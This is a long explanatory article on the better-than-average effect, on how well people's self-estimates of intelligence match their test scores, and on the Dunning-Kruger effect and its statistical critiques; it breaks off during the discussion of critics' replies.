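# Can people reliably judge themselves more intelligent and more moral than average?

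## What does it mean to be above average, and how many people think they are?

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person on desirable qualities. Psychologists have found it in students, drivers, professors and prisoners, and for qualities as different as intelligence, leadership and honesty. Most people who consider whether they are smarter and more moral than most others conclude that they are, and they cannot all be right. Psychologists usually treat the effect as a form of self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants.

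To be smarter than most people, someone has to outscore more than half of some group on some measure of intelligence, and the result can depend on which group and measure we choose. A physics student may rank in the middle of her department but far above the middle of her country. Intelligence has tests, though imperfect ones, but it is much harder to say what would make someone more moral than most people, because morality has no test that everyone accepts and people can define it by the virtues they happen to have.

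### Averages, percentiles and errors

"Average" can mean the mean or the median. Suppose five people take a test and score 20, 70, 75, 80 and 85. The mean, the total divided by five, is 66. Four of the five scored above it because the one very low score pulls it down, so most of the group is above average in this sense. The median is the middle score, 75, and only two people scored above it. No more than half of any group can be above its median. Test makers scale IQ scores to fall roughly evenly around 100, so the mean and median IQ are nearly the same, but nobody knows how honesty is distributed.

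A percentile gives a person's rank in a group, so someone at the 70th percentile does better than 70 percent of the group. A correlation measures how closely two measures go together. It ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), and it is negative when one measure rises as the other falls. Height and weight correlate positively, for example, though many tall people are light.

An effect size measures a difference relative to the spread of people's answers. For example, people might rate their honesty on a seven-point scale where 4 means "about the same as the average person". If their ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.25, the effect size is the 1-point difference from 4 divided by 1.25, or 0.8. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

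Regression to the mean follows from any imperfect correlation. The students with the best marks on Monday's quiz will on average do worse on Friday's, because some of them were lucky on Monday. The same holds for self-ratings. If they correlated at 0.5 with test scores, people who rated themselves two standard deviations above the mean would on average score only one standard deviation above it.

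Bias and accuracy are separate, and self-ratings can do well on one and badly on the other. Accuracy here means ranking people in the right order. If three students score 50, 60 and 70 but guess that they scored 60, 70 and 80, their guesses are ten points too high but rank them perfectly. If they had guessed 70, 50 and 60, their guesses would have no bias overall, but the order would be wrong. The better-than-average effect is a finding about bias, so it doesn't show how well self-ratings rank people by ability.

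### Four ways of asking

In the meta-analysis *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) statistically combined the results of the published studies. They sorted the studies by which of four methods each one used.

In the direct method, people compare themselves with the average person on a single scale. In the indirect method, they rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. The psychologist Mark Alicke used the indirect method in 1985 with college students and 154 personality traits. The students rated themselves higher than average on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones. In the forced-choice method, people can only answer "above average" or "below average". In a survey of about a million American students taking the SAT, a college entrance test,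 60 percent put themselves above average in athletics, 70 percent in leadership and 85 percent in getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94 percent of the teaching staff said they were above-average teachers. In the percentile method, people estimate what percentage of the group they rank above.

| Method | What the participant does | Average effect size | Effect size if publication bias were severe |
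|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Compares self with the average person on one scale | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Indirect | Rates self and the average person separately | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Forced choice | Answers "above" or "below" | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Percentile | Estimates own rank in the group | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The percentile method gives the clearest evidence of bias because it compares people's self-ratings with the median. With the other three methods, most people could be right to call themselves above average, as in the example of the five test scores. People may also take "average" to mean something other than the median. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, cite evidence that when judging an easy ability, people picture the average person as someone below the median, so they can rate themselves above that person without claiming to be above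 the median.

Ola Svenson published the best-known percentile study, a survey of drivers, in 1981. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated it with 1,203 Americans, who ranked themselves among the drivers in their own state. On Svenson's scale of ten bands, 93 percent put themselves in the safer half and 91 percent in the more skilled half. Svenson had found 88 percent for safety and 93 percent for skill among Americans, and 77 and 69 percent among Swedes. When Koppel and colleagues added an answer of exactly "50% (average)", the share who claimed above-median skill fell to 78 percent.

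If 93 in 100 drivers call themselves safer than the median driver, at most 50 of those 93 can be right. A driver's claim to be safer than the median is then hardly better evidence than a coin toss, although any particular driver who makes it may be right.

Even the percentile method has a gap in it, which economists noticed before most psychologists did. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, argued that a majority can rank itself above the median without anyone having made an error, provided that people are unsure of their own ability. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give an example. Imagine equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, whose chances of an accident in a year are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows at the start which type they are. After a year, 1/5 of the bad drivers, 3/5 of the middling ones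 and all of the good ones have had no accident, which makes 3/5 of all drivers. What should a driver with a clean year conclude? The chance of being a good driver, given the clean record, is

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1) = 5/9.

So each of these drivers has a better than even chance of being in the top third, and 60 percent of the population can reasonably conclude from their evidence that they are probably better than most. This happens because many people have mildly encouraging evidence and fewer have strongly discouraging evidence.

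The argument has a testable limit. If a share x of a group each believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top y, then q times x can be no greater than y, because otherwise their beliefs would imply more people in the top y than can be there. Benoît and colleagues apply this test to Svenson's American drivers, 82.5 percent of whom put themselves in the top 30 percent. If each of them meant that they were "more likely than not" to be there, q is 50 percent and the product is about 41 percent, well above the limit of 30. In the replication by Koppel and colleagues, about 71 percent of drivers put themselves in the top 30 percent for safety and 61 percent for skill, on the original scale. The products are roughly 35 and 30 percent, so the safety ratings still fail the test and the skill ratings are about at the limit. These calculations depend on a guess about what the drivers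 meant by their answers.

Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments with money at stake. In one, 129 people could bet on their own score in an easy quiz or on a draw of poker chips with even odds. When the bet was that they would finish in the top 30 percent, 52 percent chose it over the draw. If they had judged themselves accurately, at least half of them would have finished there, but only a third did. In the other experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. The mean answer should have been about 50 percent, but it was 67. Both results show real overrating, but the quizzes were easy and the stakes were small. In the second experiment, a student who overstated the chance by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average. People also like betting on themselves for its own sake, which may explain some of the excess.

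### How large the effect is

Across 124 articles and 291 samples, Zell and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.78, with a margin of error from 0.71 to 0.84. Typical effects in social psychology are nearer 0.4. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.78 means that about 78 people in 100 place themselves above the midpoint. The studies covered more than 950,000 people, though all but about 45,000 came from five samples. Leaving those five out made no difference to the result.

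The size of the effect varied a great deal. It was 0.89 for personality traits and 0.51 for abilities, perhaps because it is easier to check whether someone can do algebra than whether someone is considerate. In studies that asked about both, the effect was larger for having good qualities than for lacking bad ones. It shrank with age, from a predicted 0.88 at twenty to 0.44 at seventy. It did not differ between men and women, or between students and other adults.

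Publication bias could inflate all of these figures, because the meta-analysis included only published work and journals may prefer striking results. Zell and colleagues recalculated the effect under several assumptions about how strongly journals favour results that show it. Most of the assumptions barely changed it. Under the harshest, which assumes a strong preference, the overall figure fell to 0.50, which is still of medium size, but the figure for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09, which is almost nothing. There is no particular reason to believe the harshest assumption. But intelligence is an ability, and the evidence that people overrate their abilities in general is less secure than the evidence that they overrate their characters.

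Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the effect is specific to Western cultures. In eleven studies that tested European Americans and East Asians in the same way, the effect was 0.98 for the Americans and 0.40 for the East Asians. Three of those studies separated traits valued in individualist cultures, such as independence, from traits valued in collectivist cultures, such as loyalty. On the individualist traits, the effect was 1.20 for the Americans and 0.41 for the East Asians. On the collectivist traits, it was about the same for both groups, at 0.96 and 1.03. People everywhere seem to rate themselves above average on traits their own culture admires, but three studies are weak evidence for such a general claim.

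Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *On being better than average in values*. They asked 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia how important various values were to them and to most other people. They used the indirect method because a direct comparison can lead participants to suspect that the researcher is looking for a difference. In all three countries, people rated the values they cared about as more important to themselves than to others. Results for particular values varied more between countries. On a six-point scale, Americans rated the importance of benevolence at 5.06 for themselves and 4.54 for others, whereas Malaysians rated it at 4.81 and 4.80. But people in all three countries thought power mattered a good deal more to others than to themselves.

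### Why people place themselves high

Part of the explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. Alicke's 1985 study gave early evidence for this self-enhancement motive when it found that students claimed desirable traits most strongly if they thought a person could control them. *Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect* (Ziano, Mok and Feldman, 2020) repeated the study with 1,573 Americans and 149 traits. It again found that the more desirable a trait was, the more people thought it described them rather than others, and desirability accounted for about 54 percent of the variation. Controllability also strengthened this effect again, but by only about a third as much as in the original study (0.07 against 0.21), so the finding that pointed most directly to a motive is real but rather weak.

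Other evidence for the motive does not depend on controllability. Zell and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathon Brown in which people who had just received bad news about their intelligence showed a larger effect than people who had received no news. In another experiment, Alicke and his co-workers showed participants their own earlier self-ratings but presented them as the average person's, and the participants then rated themselves higher. The effect also persists when people answer while distracted. Distraction makes it hard to compare oneself carefully with others, which suggests that people give a ready-made answer such as "I'm better than average".

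Self-verification theory offers another explanation for some of this. It holds that people look for information that confirms what they already believe about themselves, flattering or not. Someone who is sure they are clever may respond to a bad result by recalling past successes, perhaps more because they dislike being contradicted than because they need praise. Existing experiments do not cleanly separate these two motives. They do make it unlikely that people are only pretending, since people who call themselves above average will bet money on it.

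The cognitive explanations don't depend on vanity. The main one is egocentrism, which means that people think mostly about themselves when they compare themselves with others. When asked whether they drive better than most, they recall that they drive well and forget that most other people do too. *When good = better than average* gives reasons why people overlook others: what they know about themselves is more accessible, more vivid and often more reliable.

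That last reason can make the tilt sensible. Suppose a student expects scores on a quiz to be about 5 out of 10, takes it, and gets 9. She has good grounds to think the quiz was easier than she expected, so she raises her guess about the other students' scores, but only to about 7, because she has seen just one score. She concludes that she did better than most. If every student got 9, they may all reason this way, and their conclusion will be wrong even though their reasoning was sensible.

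Focalism is a related tendency to give too much weight to whatever the question puts first. The better-than-average effect is larger when people are asked "How honest are you compared with the average person?" than when they are asked "How honest is the average person compared with you?" People also generally prefer individuals to crowds. They rate their partners, their children and even randomly chosen strangers as above average, apparently because a single person is easier to like than an abstract average.

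None of these accounts explains all the results. In the indirect method, people rate themselves and others separately, which should remove most of the egocentrism and focalism, yet the effect is still 0.70. A liking for individuals cannot explain why people also rank themselves above particular other individuals. Something like a motive therefore seems necessary, but the results on difficult skills show that it is not sufficient.

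### Hard skills, where the effect reverses

People consistently rate themselves below average in some domains, such as juggling (Moore and Small, 2007). Justin Kruger showed this pattern in 1999, when he asked 37 students at Cornell University to place themselves among their classmates on eight skills, using a scale where 50 marks the median. Korbmacher and colleagues put the same questions to 240 American online workers.

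| Skill | Mean percentile, Kruger's students | Mean percentile, Korbmacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Most people cannot be worse than the median juggler, just as most cannot be better than the median driver. Egocentrism predicts both mistakes. People who cannot juggle focus on their own lack of skill and forget that nearly everyone else lacks it too. Consistent with this, people's ratings of their own skill in the replication strongly predicted the percentile they gave themselves, and their ratings of other people's skill added almost nothing. The meta-analysis found the same reversal in seven studies that covered both kinds of skill, with an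 effect of 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones.

Korbmacher and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the skills. People who judged how well they drive an automatic car in their own country placed themselves at the 66th percentile. Others, who judged how well they would drive a manual car abroad on the opposite side of the road, placed themselves at the 41st. But difficulty made almost no difference for saving money, where people placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile whether the task was to save 3 percent of their income or 20 percent. Participants in the replication also rated the easy skills as more desirable, so a wish to look good may still explain part of the gap.

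By this logic, everyday honesty is more like riding a bicycle than juggling. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so someone who thinks only of their own record will find plenty to approve of. Intelligence is harder to place because people use it in both easy and hard tasks. In 2005 the economists Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let people choose whether to earn a bonus by finishing in the top half on a vocabulary test or by a die roll with even odds. When the test was hard and the bonus was real money, most chose the die, which suggested that they expected to do worse than others. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online, and nearly three-quarters chose the test. Some of them said they preferred to control the outcome, so choosing the test did not always mean that people thought they were above the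 median.

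## How well do people know their own intelligence?

Researchers can compare people's beliefs about their own intelligence with their test scores. About half of Americans have an above-average IQ, but a clear majority claim to be more intelligent than average.

Heck, Simons and Chabris (2018), in *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence*, asked 1,838 Americans by telephone in 2009 and another 983 online in 2011 whether they agreed with the statement "I am more intelligent than the average person". They weighted the answers to match the census for sex, age and race. Across both surveys, 65 percent agreed, 23 percent disagreed and the rest didn't know. About 71 percent of men agreed, compared with 60 percent of women. Only 2.3 percent of the telephone calls led to a complete interview, which might have skewed that sample, but the online survey gave almost the same result.

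People's answers had some connection with reality. In both surveys, 73 percent of graduates said they were more intelligent than average, compared with 55 percent of people without a degree by telephone and 62 percent online. Test norms suggest that between 81 and 84 percent of American graduates have an above-average IQ, as do about 47 percent of Americans with only a high school diploma. As a group, then, graduates slightly underestimated themselves, while people without degrees overestimated themselves. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that low scorers on a test overestimate their performance most, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. The comparison is also rough, because Heck and colleagues did not test anyone's intelligence.

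### Self-estimates compared with test scores

Other researchers have compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) combined 154 correlations from 41 such studies. The average correlation was 0.33, but individual results ranged from −0.25 to 0.85.

A correlation of 0.33 means that self-estimates only slightly improve a guess at someone's IQ. If we know nothing about a person, our best guess is 100, with a typical error of 15 points, the standard deviation of IQ. If we know how intelligent the person thinks they are, the typical error falls to 14.16 points. An intelligence test with a reliability of 0.90 (where 1 would mean no random error) has a typical error of 4.74 points. Self-estimates would need to correlate with test scores at about 0.95 to be that precise.

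People judge their other abilities about as accurately as they judge their intelligence. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses on subjects from schoolwork and sport to medical skills. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29. It was highest for language competence, at 0.63, and lowest for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, at 0.09. The other 20 meta-analyses fell between 0.15 and 0.39. Some of the 22 probably drew on the same studies, so their results are not all independent.

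Part of the shortfall comes from the measures, since an unreliable test would correlate poorly even with a perfect self-estimate. Ten of the meta-analyses gave results with and without a correction for this, and the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. People's knowledge of their abilities is therefore a little better than the raw figures suggest, but still modest.

These correlations are low because people misjudge themselves by different amounts and in different directions. They don't measure whether people rate themselves too high overall. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* cites one study in which people overestimated their IQ by as much as 30 points.

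### Newer studies

Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024) conducted the largest meta-analysis on this question, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. It covered 36,833 people in 115 samples and found a correlation of 0.30 between self-estimated and measured intelligence. They also recalculated the result in 4,980 ways, varying the studies included and the statistical methods. In 96 percent of these analyses the correlation was positive and statistically significant, and the average was 0.32. Three of their nine checks suggested some publication bias, though not enough to change the result much. Their data include the studies that Freund and Kasten had collected, which partly explains why the two meta-analyses agree.

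Two recent studies found weaker correlations. One of them, *Is there a correlation between self-estimated IQ and measured IQ?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024, published by the website Clearer Thinking), asked 3,688 people how many of 100 random people of their own age, gender and country they would beat on an IQ test. Their answers correlated with measured IQ at 0.23. Each participant did only a random selection of the 62 tasks, which probably made individual scores less precise and lowered the correlation.

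*Self-assessed intelligence is a self-esteem variable, not a test proxy measure* (Furnham and Semmelink, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between self-rated intelligence and test scores, which was not statistically significant. In its larger sample of almost 1,900 people, self-rated intelligence correlated with personality traits such as conscientiousness (0.25) and curiosity (0.23). The paper concludes that a self-estimate reflects how people feel about themselves more than how they would score on a test. That may be partly true, but only 199 participants took the intelligence test, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.25. The test also mainly measured how quickly people process information, which may not be what they had in mind when they rated their intelligence.

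### What a self-rating is worth

Suppose that self-ratings and ability both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.29, the average that Zell and Krizan found. How likely is someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation above the mean to be above average in ability?

Someone who rates themselves one standard deviation above average has an expected ability of 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 standard deviations above average. People with this self-rating vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.29²) = 0.957. Average ability is therefore 0.29 / 0.957 = 0.30 of these standard deviations below their expected ability. About 62 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so they have about a 62 percent chance of being above average. Our best guess of their IQ is 104, with a 95 percent range from about 76 to 132.

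The self-rating in this example is high even compared with other people's self-ratings, which are also high. Furnham and Semmelink asked people to rate their intelligence from 1 to 100, and the mean answer was 76, with a standard deviation of 14, so an answer one standard deviation above the mean was 90. An answer of 70 was below the mean, though the person who gave it may have meant that they were fairly bright. By the same calculation, that person would have only about a 45 percent chance of being above average.

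Most people who say they are above average are making a weaker claim than the person in the example. If 65 percent of people make it, and they are the 65 percent with the highest self-ratings, then the claimants are everyone with a self-rating above −0.385. To find how many of them are right, we can count them in two groups. For two bell curves that correlate at 0.29, the share of people who are above the mean on both is

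1/4 + arcsin(0.29) / 2π = 0.2968.

The second group is the 15 percent of people whose self-ratings lie between −0.385 and 0. About 47.7 percent of them are above average in ability, which adds 0.15 × 0.477 = 0.0716. Across both groups, 36.84 percent of the population claim to be above average and are right, which is 57 percent of the 65 percent who make the claim.

If people had no idea how intelligent they were, 50 percent of those who claim to be above average would be right by chance. If people ranked themselves perfectly but 65 percent still made the claim, 77 percent of the claims would be right, because only 50 of every 65 could be. So 57 percent is about a quarter of the way from chance to the best possible result. Of the 35 percent who do not claim to be above average, about 38 percent are.

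A test score is much better evidence than a person's own judgment. Suppose someone scores 115, one standard deviation above the mean, on a test with a reliability of 0.90. Some of that score is probably luck, so our best estimate of their true score (their average over many sittings, if practice didn't help) is 100 + 0.90 × 15 = 113.5. The standard deviation around this estimate is 15 × √(0.90 × 0.10) = 4.5. An IQ of 100 is 13.5 / 4.5 = 3 of these standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that the person is above average in what the test measures is over 99 percent.

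The table shows the results of the same method for other correlations. Each row describes someone one standard deviation above the mean on the evidence in the first column.

| Evidence | Correlation with performance | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating of nonverbal skills (Zell and Krizan) | 0.09 | 54% |
| Self-rating of memory (Zell and Krizan) | 0.15 | 56% |
| Self-rating of ability, average of 22 meta-analyses (Zell and Krizan) | 0.29 | 62% |
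| Self-rating of intelligence (Freund and Kasten) | 0.33 | 64% |
| Self-rating of numerical ability (Patzl and colleagues) | 0.43 | 68% |
| Self-rating of language competence (Zell and Krizan) | 0.63 | 79% |
| Score on a test with a reliability of 0.90 | 0.95 (with the true score) | over 99% |

### What makes self-estimates more accurate

People judge themselves more accurately when the question is specific. Zell and Krizan were able to compare specific and general self-ratings in seven meta-analyses, and found that specific ratings correlated with performance at 0.28 and general ones at 0.18. A basketball player probably knows how often she makes her free throws, but "athletic" could mean several things, and she may pick the meaning that suits her. "Intelligent" is at least as open to interpretation. Someone who reads widely and someone who is quick with figures can each define intelligence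 by their own strength. In a 2014 Iowa State University press release, Krizan advised employers to have people evaluate themselves against specific measures, which limit how they can interpret an ability.

People also seem to judge their abilities more accurately on familiar and simple tasks. Correlations were 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, and 0.32 for simple tasks but 0.20 for very complex ones. Each of these comparisons rests on only two meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The evidence on numerical ability is firmer. Patzl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 for numerical ability, 0.31 for general intelligence and 0.25 for spatial ability. This may be because sums have clear right answers and most people learned at school how good they were at them, while few have been graded on spatial tasks such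 as mentally rotating shapes.

The evidence is less clear on whether people judge themselves more accurately when given a specific comparison group, such as other students at their school. Freund and Kasten found that naming a group raised the correlation by about 0.14 compared with a scale from low to high ability. Patzl and colleagues found a similar difference, but it was no longer significant once they controlled for the type of ability and the type of participant. The highest correlation for any group in Freund and Kasten's data, about 0.78 after statistical adjustment, came from 42 women who compared themselves with a named group in a 1974 study. But another 43 women in the same study showed a correlation of 0.04, so chance may explain much of the high figure.

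Taking a test before rating oneself makes little difference to accuracy. In the four meta-analyses with data on this, the correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.27 when people rated themselves before the task and 0.29 when they rated themselves after it. One reason may be that people usually rate themselves before they learn their results. Another is that a test feels easier to people who already think they are good at it, even if they do no better than others.

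Feedback is the most likely explanation for many of these differences. People who speak a foreign language badly find out when nobody understands them, but people who misjudge a liar may never find out. Patzl and colleagues also found a higher correlation among students (0.33) than in the general population (0.25), even though students are more alike in ability, which should lower it. Students get more marks, and many of those in psychology studies have taken intelligence tests. *Children's self-estimates of IQ become more accurate with age* (Dolan, 2025) describes Estonian research in which children's self-ratings were only weakly related to their IQ until they were about ten. The change could come from school marks or from growing up.

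These comparisons are between groups that also differ in other ways, and Freund and Kasten could not test the effect of earlier feedback because too few studies had recorded it. Experiments do show that feedback changes what people believe about themselves. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* (2023), people who did badly on a knowledge test and saw how they compared with others lowered their opinion of their knowledge, while those who did well kept theirs. False feedback also changed beliefs in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, where researchers gave people made-up results and those told they were below average lowered their opinion of their memory. Someone who has had years of undeserved praise or criticism may therefore be confident in a mistaken view of their own ability.

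### What an intelligence test leaves out

Intelligence tests consist of clear problems with known answers. They don't measure whether someone notices that a problem exists, asks for advice, or gives up a favourite theory when the evidence contradicts it, all of which are part of what people usually mean by good judgement. They don't measure resistance to bias either, and high scorers don't seem any less prone to the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people.

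The Cognitive Reflection Test comes closer to measuring one part of judgement, the habit of checking an answer that feels right. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025), participants thought they had solved an average of 4.31 out of six such problems but had solved 3.01. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.38, so people were not much better at judging their answers to six problems they had just seen than at judging their intelligence in general.

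A high IQ is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than of intelligence. As an illustration, if judgement correlated with IQ at 0.5, someone with an IQ of 115 would have about a 72 percent chance of having above-average judgement. If the correlation were 0.3, the chance would be 62 percent, about the same as the chance that someone with a high self-rating has above-average ability.

People can know where they stand on the abilities that tests measure, mostly by looking at their results on a good test that compares them with a suitable group. Many free online IQ tests are of doubtful quality. Even on good tests, people tend to score higher when they take them again, although their underlying ability has probably changed little. A first score on a standardised test is therefore better evidence than the best of five attempts.

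## Do the least able overestimate themselves most?

David Dunning and Justin Kruger described the Dunning-Kruger effect in 1999. The name refers both to the finding that low scorers overestimate themselves most and to the explanation that they lack the skill to see their own mistakes. Most researchers accept the finding, at least when they sort people by test score, but they have argued about the explanation for more than twenty years.

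If the explanation is right, people who wrongly believe they are intelligent cannot discover their mistake by thinking it over, because they would be relying on the ability they lack. If it is wrong, low scorers may judge themselves about as well as higher scorers do, and look worse only because someone near the bottom of a scale has more room to guess too high than too low.

### The 1999 experiments

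In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave four tests to students at Cornell University. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The second had 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law school entrance exam, the third had 20 grammar questions, and the fourth had ten logic problems about cards. After each test, the students estimated their percentile among their fellow students, and on all but the humour test they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

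| Test | Students | Actual percentile of the bottom quarter | Their estimate of their ability | Their estimate of their test rank | Questions right, guessed and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

The top quarter underestimated themselves. On the logic test they ranked at the 86th percentile but guessed the 68th, and on the grammar test they ranked at the 89th but guessed the 70th. The low scorers, like nearly everyone else, thought they were a little above average. They did not think they were better than the high scorers, although popular accounts of the effect often suggest they did.

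Some of the groups were small. The bottom quarter on the logic test had 11 people. They were also students at a selective university, so they were weak only compared with their classmates.

Kruger and Dunning argue that the least able overestimate themselves because they lack metacognition, the ability to judge the quality of their own thinking or performance. In grammar, for example, people need to know the same rules to write a correct sentence and to tell whether a sentence is correct. People who don't know the rules will make mistakes and fail to notice them. They usually give the answer that seems best to them, so they will come away thinking they did well.

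To test this, the researchers invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar group back a few weeks later and asked them to mark five other students' tests. The top quarter's marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66, and the bottom quarter's at 0.37. Both groups then looked at their own tests again. The top quarter raised their estimates of their rank, apparently because they had assumed other people found the test as easy as they did. The bottom quarter did not lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work than their own.

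The most direct test was a training experiment with the card problems. In each problem, you see four cards and a rule, and must decide which cards you need to turn over to test it. For example, the cards might read A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4. Many people choose the 7, but nothing on its back could break the rule, because the rule doesn't require a card with an odd number to have a vowel.

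After the test, half of the 140 students spent about ten minutes on a training packet that taught them how to solve such problems, while the rest did something unrelated. All of them then marked which of their own answers they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, students with training judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for students without it. The trained low scorers also lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to the truth, while the untrained low scorers raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Training did less to correct the trained low scorers' estimate of their rank on the test, which fell from the 51st percentile to the 32nd, still well above their true position.

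This is good evidence that people can fail to see their errors because they don't know the right method. But the card problems suit this explanation unusually well. All ten have the same form, so a student who misunderstands one will probably get all of them wrong with the same confidence, and few real tasks are like this. The training also came close to giving students the answers, and almost anyone can find their mistakes once they have those.

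Kruger and Dunning also reported that differences in metacognitive skill, meaning how well people could tell which of their answers were right, accounted for how much they overestimated themselves. In the bottom quarter, this is nearly true by definition. Suppose a student got all ten problems wrong but believes that six of her answers are right. She has judged four answers correctly and overestimated her score by six. If she believes that only three are right, she has judged seven correctly and overestimated by three. For anyone who scores zero, the two numbers always add up to ten, so one determines the other.

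### How random numbers produce the same graph

The main objection to the Dunning-Kruger effect is that a similar pattern appears in random data. Suppose a computer gives each of 10,000 imaginary people a test percentile and a self-rating, choosing the two numbers randomly and independently. We then divide the people into quarters by test score.

The bottom quarter lie between the 0th and 25th percentiles, so their average percentile is 12.5. If self-ratings are unrelated to ability and average 50 overall, the bottom quarter's will average about 50 too, and they will seem to overestimate themselves by about 37.5 points. The top quarter, whose average percentile is 87.5, will seem to underestimate themselves by the same amount.

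Kruger and Dunning expected this objection and replied that it predicts equal errors at both ends, whereas their bottom quarter had erred nearly four times as much as their top quarter. But the errors would be equal only if self-ratings averaged 50, and real ones average more because of the better-than-average effect. On the humour and logic tests, students put their ability at the 66th percentile on average. The table shows what happens when the imaginary people's self-ratings also average 66. In the last column, they have a little self-knowledge too, so each extra ten points of true rank adds one point to their self-rating.

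| Quarter, by score | Actual average percentile | Self-rating, random around 50 | Self-rating, random around 66 | Self-rating around 66 with a trace of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 50 | 66 | 62 |
| Second | 37.5 | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| Third | 62.5 | 50 | 66 | 67 |
| Top | 87.5 | 50 | 66 | 70 |

In the last column, the bottom quarter overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter underestimate themselves by about 18. In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the bottom quarter put their test result at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th. The imaginary people produce nearly the same graph, although they are all equally good at judging themselves.

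The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) bases its version of this argument on autocorrelation, the correlation of a variable with itself. Overestimation is the self-rating minus the score, and the famous graph compares it with the score, so the score is part of both quantities. If scores and self-ratings are uncorrelated and have the same spread, overestimation will correlate with the score at −1/√2, or about −0.71. The blog concludes that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology".

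That conclusion goes too far. If real people knew nothing about their own ability, like the imaginary people, the low scorers among them really would be overestimating themselves. If people knew their rank perfectly, the bottom quarter would put themselves at the 12.5th percentile on average and the top quarter at the 87.5th, and sorting them by score would reveal no error. A flat line of self-ratings therefore shows that people know little about where they stand, but it doesn't show that low scorers know less than high scorers, which is what Kruger and Dunning needed to show.

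Luck on the test adds to the pattern. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes the usual analysis as "double dipping", because researchers use the same test score to rank people and to calculate their error. Someone who guesses badly on a few questions will fall into a lower group and also seem to have overestimated themselves. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, point out that this effect, known as regression to the mean, can make low performers look overconfident even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated. They correct for it with a second measure of performance, because bad luck on one test doesn't usually recur on the next.

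### Critics and replies

Joachim Krueger, a different person from Justin Kruger, was among the first to publish this objection. In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect together explain why low scorers make larger errors. When they statistically removed either effect, the errors of low and high scorers became equal. They also ran a replication, in which neither metacognitive skill nor any of several other traits accounted for the errors.

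Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, replied in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008) with studies of real exams and competitions. In one study, 124 psychology students estimated their results just after an exam. The bottom quarter thought they were at the 61st percentile and had scored 30.4 points out of 40, but they were at the 15th percentile and had scored 22.2. The researchers then used a second exam five weeks later to work out how much of the students' scores was due to luck. Correcting for luck reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 8.4 points to 7.2, but it reduced the top quarter's underestimate from 1.7 points to 0.2.

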